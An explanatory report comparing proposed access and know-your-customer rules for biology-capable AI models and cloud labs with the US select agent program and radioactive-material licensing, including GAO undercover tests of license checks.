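# Registration and access rules for AI models and cloud laboratories

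## What are registration and access rules, and what would they control?

Registration and access rules determine who may hold a dangerous material or use a powerful tool, what evidence applicants must first provide, and what happens to people who break the terms. Governments apply them to pathogens, explosives, radioactive sources and some chemicals. Researchers now propose similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI) models that can help with biology, and AI companies already have some of their own.

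In the United States, a laboratory needs a certificate of registration to possess, use or transfer a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on a federal list. This rule appears in *Registration and related security risk assessments* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Before granting a certificate, the government must also approve a named Responsible Official at the laboratory, based on a security risk assessment in which the FBI checks whether any legal grounds bar that person from access.

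A person who wants to ask an AI model about the same pathogen may need only an account, or no account at all. In April 2024 OpenAI announced, in *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, that people could use its chatbot without signing up. The company's help page *Phone only signups* lists thirteen countries where new users can generally open an account with only a phone number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for identity documents in "a few use cases", according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. An ordinary account is not enough for software developers who want to build on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized life sciences model. They need an eligibility review and organizational approval, according to the company's *Rosalind* page.

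ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how such models can retrieve and combine scientific information, help plan experiments, write code and troubleshoot. These models take requests in ordinary language on any subject, so the people asking about virology are a small part of a very large and mostly unidentified group of users.

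### Registration, licenses, customer checks and managed access

Registration means entering a person or institution on an official list, after checks, as a condition of lawful possession or use. A license is official permission for a named holder to do specified things under conditions, and the authority that grants it can suspend or withdraw it. Actual schemes blur the two. The select agent certificate is called a registration but is in substance a license, because it covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, lasts at most three years, and requires the laboratory to get approval before changing any of these. The difference matters for AI because keeping a list of users takes fairly little work, while a permission with conditions needs staff to set the conditions, consider requests for changes and check that holders comply.

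Know your customer (KYC) is a supplier's duty or practice of checking who a customer is and whether the request fits that customer. It comes from banking, where banks must verify customers' identities and refuse service to people under sanctions, and then monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes applying KYC to biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, and Evo 2 generates long stretches of DNA. Most of these tools work on sequences and structures rather than requests in plain words, so training them to refuse harmful requests, as developers do with chatbots, achieves little. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety then depends more on measures outside the model's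 own judgment, such as access control.

Feldman and colleagues describe a scheme that would split the vetting between the company hosting the tool and the researcher's institution. A researcher would apply through a university, hospital, government laboratory or company, which would confirm the person's identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The host would decide which institutions to trust, screen the tool's outputs and watch for behavior that didn't match the declared purpose. The argument for this split is that institutions already vet the people they hire and review their laboratory work, while the host can see how people use the tool.

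Under managed access, a developer gives different users different levels of access according to risk and verification. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels. It proposes releasing only the lowest level fully and openly, and asking users of the other three to meet some test of legitimacy. A trusted access program is a managed access scheme in which a company gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. OpenAI has one for biology research. Outside industry, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans stricter verification for users of the higher-risk tools and data in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine.

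These arrangements make different parties responsible for the check, and the penalties for a breach vary widely. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. The same maximum applies to anyone who transfers a select agent with reason to believe that the recipient is unregistered, and members of certain barred groups face up to ten years for possession. The law goes beyond registration for the smallpox virus, imposing a near-total ban with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

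Private schemes rely on contracts. An organization that gives false information on OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form commits a material breach, and the company may then suspend or end its access without a refund and pursue legal remedies. Losing access would be a minor setback for someone planning serious harm but could harm a university much more, which is why Feldman and colleagues aim their penalties at institutions. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its researchers, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded. The threat works on organizations with a reputation and continuing research to protect, but much less on one set up as a front.

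### Identity, legitimacy and intent

Whoever reviews an application has to determine who the applicant is, whether the stated purpose is legitimate, and what the applicant actually intends. The available evidence gets much worse with each question.

An identity check tests whether an applicant is the real person or organization named. Anthropic accepts a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and may ask for a live selfie. It also asks organizations for a legal name, an address and a business registration number. People can forge or borrow documents, but this evidence is still strong because a government created the record for its own reasons, usually long before the applicant's request, and a checker can compare it with a face or a company register.

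Anthropic does not accept student cards or employee badges as proof of identity. That is sensible, but a badge can help show legitimacy. A legitimacy check looks for evidence that an identified applicant has a lawful and plausible reason for the access requested. A passport does not provide that evidence, so OpenAI asks applicants to its biology program for a verifiable affiliation, authority to apply on the organization's behalf, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission.

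Much of the evidence that a user is legitimate comes from other people's judgments, such as an employer's decision to hire the person, a funder's decision to pay for the project, or a biosafety committee's approval of the protocol. A checker can also compare the user's stated purpose with the request. For example, Feldman and colleagues note that a researcher developing an influenza vaccine has good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The same output would call for a closer look if the user had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes. However, these checks favor people with a conventional employer. Carter and Butchello want criteria that researchers in diverse circumstances can meet, and Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an unaffiliated scientist and take responsibility for the result.

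Intent leaves no comparable record before anyone acts on it, and it may change after approval. The request itself doesn't settle the matter either, because the materials and technology of weapons work often overlap with those of ordinary biological research, as Chan and colleagues note. A dishonest applicant can give a true name and employer and make the same request as an honest one.

Checkers infer intent from things they can observe, such as a person's status. The U.S. Code bars several groups from access to select agents, including fugitives, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, people dishonorably discharged from the armed forces, and members of terrorist organizations. An official can look up most of these facts, but they are crude proxies for intent because most people with a criminal record have no interest in pathogens, and someone without a record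 might.

The other substitute is conduct. A separate offense in the same title makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies under the circumstances. A prosecutor can therefore argue from what the person possessed. The nearest equivalent for AI tools is monitoring over time, with a human reviewer stepping in once small mismatches between declared and actual use add up. Feldman and colleagues accept that a patient insider with a genuine affiliation would remain hard to detect.

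Experience with synthetic DNA suggests that rules can easily neglect intent. Edward You, who went to FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, helped write the 2010 federal guidance for companies that make DNA to order. He recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. The group developed lists and screens for the orders but did much less about intent, partly, he says, because its members knew more about biology than about human behavior.

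### Materials, services and information

What a rule can achieve also depends on the kind of thing it controls. A vial of a pathogen is a physical material, kept in a room that the state can certify and an inspector can visit. Anyone who wants some has to obtain it from a holder or from nature, and each transfer can be checked. Control is still imperfect, because microbes multiply and a small sample can become a large one. Chan and colleagues point out that biological and digital artifacts are both far harder to account for than the uranium and plutonium around which governments built their inspection systems.

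A service is something a supplier does for a customer, such as making a piece of DNA, running an experiment, or returning a model's answer. Because the supplier takes part in every use, it can refuse a request, keep a log, or stop serving someone. Cloud laboratories provide a service of this kind, since they are highly automated laboratories that customers operate remotely by specifying experiments in software. The instructions pass through an operator, who could hold risky ones for human approval. AI models can also write such instructions. A system called Coscientist used GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to design and run chemical reactions on automated equipment.

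AI models also reach most users as a service, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can later cut off a user but cannot take back the answers already given, which the user may save and pass on.

An AI model is information, made up of code and weights, the numerical values that training produced. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's involvement. Users can then adapt the model, remove its built-in safeguards and share it further, and Carter and Butchello observe that nobody will be able to take it back.

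Access rules give less control over things that are easier to copy, because access can be checked only when someone has to ask for it. People have to ask every time they use a service and every time a material is transferred. With a file, they have to ask only at the first release, and after that anyone who has a copy can supply others. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an inspector would not find anything missing. Withdrawing permission has little effect on someone who already has a working copy.

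Carter and Butchello consider a developer who publishes a model's code and training data but withholds the weights. A skilled user with enough computing power could train an equivalent model, so withholding the weights restricts access only while most people can't afford that computing power. The restriction weakens as prices fall.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the weights on its own machines and offering the model as a service. Google DeepMind offers both kinds of access to AlphaFold 3. Any user can reach a version of it through an API, and those who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights. The company can reconsider API access at any time, but it has to decide correctly who may have the weights before they are downloaded. Carter and Butchello therefore allow looser tests of legitimacy for hosted tools, which lets in more people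 with less paperwork.

### Where someone could check

Turning a biological idea into a physical agent takes several stages, and different parties are involved at each. Chan and colleagues describe the process from gathering information and designing a sequence, through procurement, synthesis and testing, to production at scale and possible release. They found no published case in which AI designed a novel human pathogen from end to end and experiments then confirmed it.

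| Stage | What a rule would control | Who could check the person |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information, planning | A service, if a company hosts the model; otherwise information | The model's developer or host |
| Designing a sequence | The same | The tool's host; the researcher's institution |
| Obtaining DNA, organisms or equipment | A service or a material | DNA suppliers; makers of benchtop synthesizers; the state, for listed agents |
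| Laboratory work and testing | A service or a material | The institution; a cloud laboratory's operator; state inspectors, for listed agents |
| Production at scale, release | A material | The state, mainly through criminal law |

People who favor access rules disagree more about how early to check than about whether to check. Many DNA suppliers already compare orders with lists of sequences of concern, which are DNA or RNA sequences that help make a pathogen or toxin harmful and so trigger extra checks. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it is where a digital design first becomes a physical molecule. Feldman and colleagues agree that a safeguard at synthesis matters but think it comes too late to be the only one, because by then a person may have accumulated dangerous knowledge, and a design can be sent outside the reach of one country's rules.

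Checking people earlier, when they use a model, has its own drawbacks. Far more people ask models questions than order DNA, and a question usually gives less evidence of a person's purpose than an order does. Whether the earlier check is worthwhile depends largely on uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with not having it. If a model adds little to what a library offers, checking its users does little to improve safety.

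Legal checks currently come late in the process. An American scientist must pass an FBI check before getting access to a listed pathogen, but at earlier stages suppliers and employers largely decide what to ask. Chan and colleagues identify the lack of a binding verification regime, for synthesis or for access to models, as the main gap on the regulators' side.

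## How does the US select agent program check laboratories and people?

The Federal Select Agent Program checks institutions through an application, written plans and inspections, and it checks people through an FBI search of government records. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people approved for access. For the agents it ranks as most dangerous, an institution must also judge whether its staff are suitable. The program appears to control the laboratories it knows about fairly well, but it has had much more trouble with approved insiders and undeclared material.

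### Origins in three laws

Congress built the program in stages, mostly in reaction to incidents. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they only stored one.

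Anthrax spores mailed in letters killed five people in autumn 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, made it a crime for certain groups of people to possess select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended the registration requirement to possessing and using these agents. It also barred laboratories from giving anyone access to them without government approval based on an FBI assessment, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains.

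Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, regulates agents that threaten people. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten livestock or crops. Both agencies regulate agents that threaten people and animals alike, such as the anthrax bacterium. Each institution deals mainly with one lead agency, which in 2024 was the CDC for 193 institutions and APHIS for 37.

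### How a university registers

A public university that wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, applies to the CDC because the agent is only on the health department's list. To study anthrax, it could apply to either the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. On the application form, the university describes the facility, the agents, the people who will have access, the planned work and where it will take place.

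The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* requires the university's Responsible Official to be physically present at the site, not just reachable by phone or video, and to have every registered space inspected each year. If the applicant were a private company, the FBI would assess the company and anyone who owned at least half of it or managed its work with select agents, as well as this official. Public universities are exempt from those additional checks.

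The university also writes three plans:

- The security plan starts from a risk assessment of the site and covers locks, inventories, computer systems, deliveries and suspicious visitors.
- The biosafety plan explains how staff will contain the agent and protect themselves and the public.
- The incident response plan covers theft, accidental release, security breaches, fire and severe weather.

Staff must review each plan and run a drill or exercise on it at least once a year.

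Plague bacteria belong to Tier 1, the subset of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. A 2010 presidential order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) required the agencies to create this subset. The order also recorded a concern that costly and inconsistent oversight could discourage legitimate research. For a Tier 1 agent, the university needs at least three security barriers and an intrusion alarm. Security forces or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive.

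The CDC reviews the application and sends inspectors to check it against the rooms and records. It issues a certificate once the university meets all the requirements. The process can be slow. Of the 15 new applications the program considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019.

The university has to ask the program for approval again before it changes the agents, activities or location on its certificate. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments that needed staff review, about four per registered institution. More than half of them changed the description of work the program had already approved.

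Inspectors return before each renewal, at least every three years, and may arrive unannounced in between. They can copy the university's records, which must show who entered each area containing select agents and what happened to every item in long-term storage. If they find serious violations, the program can suspend or revoke the registration, and the university must then immediately stop work and secure its stocks. It can appeal, but a revocation stays in force until the government makes its final decision.

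Each transfer from another laboratory also needs advance approval. The agency checks that the recipient's certificate covers the agent being transferred. The supplier can't rely on its own judgment that a customer is trustworthy, as a company selling ordinary laboratory chemicals might. An approval lasts 30 days and becomes void if the facts it was based on change. The recipient must confirm arrival within two business days and must promptly report any package that is more than 48 hours late.

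Small quantities of listed toxins are exempt from registration. A laboratory that transfers such a quantity must still record the recipient's identity and claimed need, and report suspicious activity to the CDC. This know-your-customer duty is part of the registration scheme but is less demanding than registration itself, because the supplier judges the recipient's claim and the government may check the records only later or not at all.

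The Department of Agriculture has parallel rules for its own agents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* covers plant diseases, and a separate part covers animal diseases.

### How a researcher gets approval

Even after the university is registered, each employee needs personal approval to have access to an agent. A researcher hired for the plague project cannot enter the laboratory unescorted until she has this approval, because the regulations define access as the ability to gain possession of an agent, even if the person never handles it. For the same reason, an unapproved cleaner or repair worker needs an approved escort wherever an agent might be within reach.

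The university identifies the researcher as someone with a legitimate need for access. She then completes form FD-961 and gets two fingerprint cards, which a local law enforcement agency has to prepare. She sends the form and cards to the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, an FBI unit set up in West Virginia in April 2003.

Walker and Cassidy (2024), who work in that unit, write that an analyst searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. The FBI's *Request for Records Disposition* lists several of these sources, including national fingerprint and crime databases, the Defense Department's records of dishonorable discharges, and an immigration register of people unlawfully in the country. The FBI reports its finding to the CDC or APHIS, which makes the decision.

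Some findings make refusal automatic. The law calls anyone in the barred groups a restricted person. Besides fugitives, people with serious convictions or a dishonorable discharge, and those who belong to or act for a terrorist organization, these groups include people who:

- are under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- use controlled substances unlawfully;
- are in the United States unlawfully;
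- are subject to certain mental health rulings or commitments; or
- are nationals of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

Officials have more discretion over people who are only under suspicion. They may refuse access to anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorism offense, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent group, or being an agent of a foreign power. They may also refuse access when necessary to protect public health and safety.

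Approval lasts up to three years. A researcher's Responsible Official can arrange for her to use it at another registered laboratory for a specified period, so she doesn't need a new assessment for every collaboration. If the government refuses her approval, she has 180 days to appeal.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines the assessment as an electronic records check. The assessment can therefore find only what an agency has already recorded, which seldom indicates much about the researcher's intentions.

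The Tier 1 rules are meant to fill part of this gap. Before the researcher can work with plague bacteria, the university must assess her suitability itself, and then keep monitoring her afterwards. Staff must report incidents or conditions, in themselves or colleagues, that could affect safe work or security. The university must also give annual briefings on recognizing and reporting suspicious behavior by insiders. Anyone with unescorted access to the smallpox virus also needs a Top Secret clearance.

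These duties involve people who see the researcher every day and might notice a change that no database would show. The regulations require procedures but set no common standard for who is suitable, so two universities could reach different conclusions about the same person. The program's annual figures include people whom the FBI identifies as restricted, but not people whom institutions reject as unsuitable. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well this part of the system works.

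Its first year also shows that checking a whole profession at once can create a backlog. In November 2003 the FBI had 3,855 pending applications, of which 628 had waited more than 45 days, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The unit fixed its processing problems and cut the total to 401 by June 2004. Checking the millions of users of an AI service would be a very different task, because the FBI was dealing with several thousand people, many of whom already worked in identifiable laboratories.

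### What the annual figures show

The newest annual report in the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, a list last copied in July 2026, covers calendar year 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---:|
| Registered institutions at year's end | 230 |
| People with current approval at year's end | 8,902 |
| Access approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
| Restricted persons identified and refused | 18 |
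| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The program refused 18 people, roughly one for every 230 approvals it granted. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had disqualifying convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. None was barred as a member of a terrorist organization. Four people appealed, all unsuccessfully.

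A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. People who know they would fail may never apply, universities have usually vetted their employees before the FBI checks them, and perhaps very few people with harmful intentions seek this kind of work. The rate suggests that the check places little burden on most applicants, but it cannot show how many dangerous people the program deterred or approved.

The details also make the nine losses look less alarming. A laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the program attributed the other eight to record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. This is a weakness of counting biological material, because an inspector can't always tell whether a discrepancy means a missing vial or a careless record.

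A release means that an agent escaped its primary containment or that a worker may have been exposed to it. Of the 273 reports, 190 came from unregistered institutions. These are typically clinical or diagnostic laboratories that receive a patient's sample and only later discover that it contains an agent. They accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release. The rules exempt such laboratories from registration as long as they report the agent and destroy or transfer it, usually within seven days. Registering them all would bring many hospitals into the system to control agents they receive only by accident.

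None of the 2024 releases caused illness. The program also reports that select agent work in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made any member of the public ill since 2003. This is encouraging, but the claim relies heavily on laboratories reporting their own accidents.

More recent figures cover only inspection reports. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 197 final reports in 2024, all within its target of 30 business days. In 2025 it issued 164, and 88 percent met the target. Funding for the two departments that run the program lapsed during 2025. A license with conditions needs a regulator that can keep working, and this program depends on annual appropriations.

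### The insider whom a records check would have passed

Congress tightened the rules in response to the anthrax letters, but the new rules might not have stopped the man the government eventually blamed. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council review found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

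If the Justice Department was right, the attacker had expertise, a respectable employer and a good reason to handle anthrax, so he would have passed an identity check and most legitimacy checks. The FBI's assessments began in 2003, two years after the attacks, and Ivins continued to work at the institute for several years after that.

A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. Some of the relevant information was available, but the people deciding on his access did not have it. The Tier 1 suitability rules, introduced in 2012, are meant to address this problem, but they still depend on people disclosing damaging information about themselves or reporting colleagues they may have known for decades.

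This matters for any system that accepts a good affiliation as evidence that a person can be trusted. An established researcher is much less likely than a random applicant to intend harm, but can do far more with the access.

### Live anthrax sent as dead

In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army facility in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax spores to other laboratories by mistake. The shipments had gone on for about a decade and reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad. Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them, but the treatment did not always work, and Dugway's tests failed to detect the spores that survived. Investigators found no resulting infections.

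Dugway was a registered laboratory with approved staff, but the checks on people and institutions were largely irrelevant because the rules do not treat dead spores as a select agent. Once Dugway had mistakenly classified the material as dead, the laboratory could send it to unregistered recipients without asking for approval, and none of the later safeguards applied.

Regulators responded in January 2017 by setting conditions for calling an agent inactivated. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory must validate its method with data and test that no viable agent remains. The scientist in charge signs a certificate that must accompany the material. The Responsible Official must investigate any failure and review the methods every year.

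Most access systems need an exemption like this because guarding harmless material as if it were dangerous is wasteful. The Dugway case shows that the exemption's safety depends heavily on whoever decides what qualifies. AI developers face a similar problem when they judge whether a model is safe enough for unrestricted use.

### Laboratories that never registered

Registration begins when someone applies, so regulators may not learn of a laboratory that doesn't apply. In December 2022 a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory that no federal inspection program had found. It contained about a thousand mice, medical test kits, and containers labeled with the names of pathogens.

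The CDC examined the Reedley site and reported no evidence of select agents. A congressional committee later criticized the agency for relying on labels and declining to test the samples, and said that one freezer had been labeled "Ebola". Federal prosecutors charged the operator in 2023 over the company's test kits, not for possessing pathogens. The case is therefore weak evidence that select agents are circulating outside the system. It suggests much more strongly that nobody was looking for unregistered laboratories, since the discovery depended on a local official enforcing building rules.

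In 2014, workers found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. Since 2003, authorities have learned of at least 100 cases in which select agents or toxins turned up at facilities not registered to hold them. That count comes from a CDC notice of September 2026, summarized in Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). In some cases, a scientist had left without handing over a collection. In others, the vials were labeled with an obsolete name, or the laboratory had stopped using the pathogen decades earlier.

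These cases look more like neglect than concealment, and they average only four or five a year. The true number could be much higher, because the agencies had no dedicated form for reporting discoveries and did not track them consistently. The CDC now proposes to create such a form and to state explicitly that anyone who finds an unregistered agent must report it immediately. It had already included a part on discoveries in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). A reporting duty should help with material forgotten in freezers, but it will do little about someone who knows the material is illegal and wants to keep it.

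### What former inspectors and auditors say

In *Catching bugs* (2023), Bill Anderson-Samways and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at the program as a possible model for AI regulation. They drew on published documents and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the program as inspectors. One of the three had since become a senior official at a laboratory that the program inspects. Two of the officials also reviewed the report for accuracy.

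All three considered registration effective, and the study concludes that the program has probably made the country safer. Its main numerical evidence is that the program suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. The study treats this as a fairly high proportion.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Three interviewees are a small sample, and former inspectors may be inclined to think well of inspection. The ten cases accumulated over 14 years, during which institutions joined and left the program, so they represent less than ten in 300 of all the institutions ever registered. A suspension shows that inspectors found a violation, but doesn't show that they prevented an outbreak or an attack. The study compares the program with a period when, according to the study, no national rules governed the use of these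 agents. Two interviewees believed that transfers had been unregulated too, but the 1996 law had introduced controls on them.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya are more critical of the program's reliance on a list. With a list, everyone knows which agents need a certificate, and inspectors have something definite to check. But a list works much less well for pathogens that someone could engineer but hasn't yet, which they consider the greatest biological danger. Canada keeps a list but also requires a license for potentially dangerous work on new engineered pathogens, and applicants must provide a risk assessment. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this combination, though they accept that even experts disagree about the risk of a pathogen nobody has made.

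The American list is a little more flexible than this criticism implies. It covers genetically modified forms of listed agents and genetic material that can produce a listed virus. In 2021 regulators added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The program also requires advance approval for a few kinds of experiment. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests, found that 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and denied eight of them. Even so, the rules apply only to dangers that officials have already named. An AI model that only provides information about an agent is not on the list, and the program probably lacks the authority to regulate it.

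In 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the select agent program was not fully independent of the institutions it regulated, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run it, have their own laboratories that work with select agents. The program had reduced this conflict of interest, for instance by having APHIS lead inspections of CDC laboratories, but had not formally assessed the remaining risks. GAO also found that the program had not identified which activities were most dangerous, so its inspections might not focus on them. The program issued a joint strategic plan in November 2018.

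It can be hard to find inspectors who are both independent and expert, since many of the people who understand high-containment work have been employed in the laboratories that need inspecting. GAO recommended better continuing training and pointed to Britain, where inspectors get more advice from outside experts. One of the former officials agreed that inspectors often lack the practical knowledge to follow the latest research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would bring in outsiders to advise inspectors or verify their work, but they see no strong case for replacing federal staff, most of whom they consider competent.

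Their AI proposals mainly concern licensing companies that develop advanced models, rather than checking users, but either kind of regulator would need technical staff. They expect recruitment to be harder than it was for the select agent program, because biologists have long worked in government laboratories and on public grants, whereas governments have struggled to hire people with AI skills.

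## How do licenses for radioactive, explosive and chemical materials check applicants?

The select agent program oversees a few hundred institutions, while licenses for radioactive materials, drugs and explosives cover many thousands of holders. Regulators can't examine all these license holders as closely as select agent institutions, so they depend more on the companies that sell the materials. The licensing schemes differ in who must apply, what evidence officials check, whether anyone visits the applicant, whether a seller can confirm the license, and what ends the license. The best evidence on how well such checks work is for radioactive sources, because GAO, the congressional auditor, has tested those checks three times using fake companies.

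### How radioactive licenses work

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to find flaws in welds. Most sources are small sealed capsules of radioactive material. Security officials worry that someone could put the material in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. In many scenarios such a bomb would kill or injure few people, but decontaminating the area would be expensive, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016).

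The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the possession and use of radioactive materials, but it has transferred much of this authority to "agreement states", which run their own compatible programs. In 2016 the United States had about 21,000 specific licenses, which an organization must obtain before it receives the material. The states administered all but 2,900 of them. Devices with very small radioactive sources, such as luminous exit signs, need no individual approval.

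Checks are stricter for larger quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories. Category 3 begins at the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times. Sources in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

An applicant describes its business, facility, safety procedures and staff. If the regulator doesn't already know the applicant, an official visits before granting the license and works through a 14-point checklist. For categories 1 and 2, officials also confirm that the applicant is ready to put the required security measures in place before any material arrives. Category 3 applicants don't go through this security review, and their first inspection may come up to a year after they get the license.

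Employees need a fingerprint and criminal history check before they can have unescorted access to category 1 or 2 radioactive material. The employer then decides whether the person is trustworthy, whereas the government makes that decision for people seeking access to select agents.

Sellers must also check licenses more strictly for category 1 and 2 material than for category 3. Before transferring category 1 or 2 material, a seller must confirm the buyer's license with the regulator or through the online License Verification System, which checks that the license is valid and covers the material, and that the buyer's recorded stock is within its limit. Sellers make about 11,000 of these transfers a year, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. For category 3, rules last updated in 1978 let a seller accept a copy of the license instead.

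### Three undercover tests

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the first test, in which GAO investigators created two companies that existed only on paper and sent almost identical applications to the NRC and an agreement state. An NRC examiner phoned to correct some deficiencies, and the license arrived about four weeks after the application, without any visit. The guidance at the time listed 12 possible checks, but examiners could skip them if nothing seemed suspicious. The state's examiner said she would inspect the office and storage area first, so the investigators, who had neither, withdrew that application.

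They then altered the NRC license to show a larger allowance and sent it to two suppliers, both of which agreed to sell. One offered twice as many machines as requested, at a volume discount. A supplier's representative said his company did not check customers' licenses with the NRC. Together, the orders would have reached category 3, which was more than the original license allowed.

The NRC suspended this type of licensing until it could decide on corrections. In a statement that July, it also disputed the danger, comparing the radiation from the bomb GAO had described to that of a CAT scan (NRC, 2007). It promised to visit every new applicant or have them come in person. In 2008 it dropped its "good faith presumption", under which examiners had assumed that applicants were honest.

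The second test, published in 2016, examined whether those visits worked. GAO rented premises for three fictitious companies and applied for a license for a category 3 source just below the category 2 threshold. It left the premises empty so that a careful visitor would have good reason to refuse a license.

Two regulators refused. One asked detailed questions about the company's history, requested business documents that the company could not produce, and could not confirm the supposed safety officer's previous employment. The other wanted to see the safety equipment and storage in place before issuing a license. An official from the third regulator accepted promises about what the company would do later and handed over the license at the end of the visit. The NRC's periodic review had rated that regulator satisfactory in every area, while one of the two that refused had recently been under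 heightened oversight. The ratings were evidently a poor guide to how an examiner would treat a fake applicant.

The investigators used the genuine license to get one seller to agree to sell and an altered version to get another to agree. Together, the two radioactive sources amounted to category 2. A single order of that size would have required the seller to contact the regulator, but neither of the separate orders did.

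GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the third test, in which the investigators sent forged licenses directly to sellers instead of applying to a regulator. Starting in 2020, they set up five shell companies in four states, with websites but no premises, NRC reports. Two American sellers each shipped a category 3 quantity. The investigators refused the packages on delivery, so the material never left the control of the seller or shipper.

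A third purchase failed because a foreign seller called the state regulator, although no American rule required the call and the seller could only lose a sale by making it. The regulator recognized the license as fraudulent and contacted the FBI, which then contacted GAO.

The investigators did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers must verify those licenses. Their tests therefore don't show whether these stronger controls work. The controls may work, and NRC interprets the investigators' decision not to test them as agreement that they do.

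### What the regulator has changed since

After the second test, the NRC trained examiners to be more skeptical and asked its regional offices and the states to assess how they conducted visits. After the third, it reminded license holders of the rules on transfers. But it has not required sellers to verify category 3 licenses, a step that would have stopped the latest purchases.

NRC staff proposed such a rule in December 2022. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", and the agency ended the rulemaking the next month, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Commissioner Wright supported minor updates but opposed the new verification duty. The commissioners had also split two to two in 2009 over whether to track category 3 sources nationally. As of March 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation on verification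 as open, and work on making licenses harder to forge had been delayed to early 2027.

The NRC has said that replacing some 20,000 paper licenses would be impractical and too expensive. That is a reasonable objection to a new electronic system, but sellers can phone the regulator while paper licenses stay in use. NRC officials told GAO that they could quickly order sellers to call, but that the danger did not justify an emergency order.

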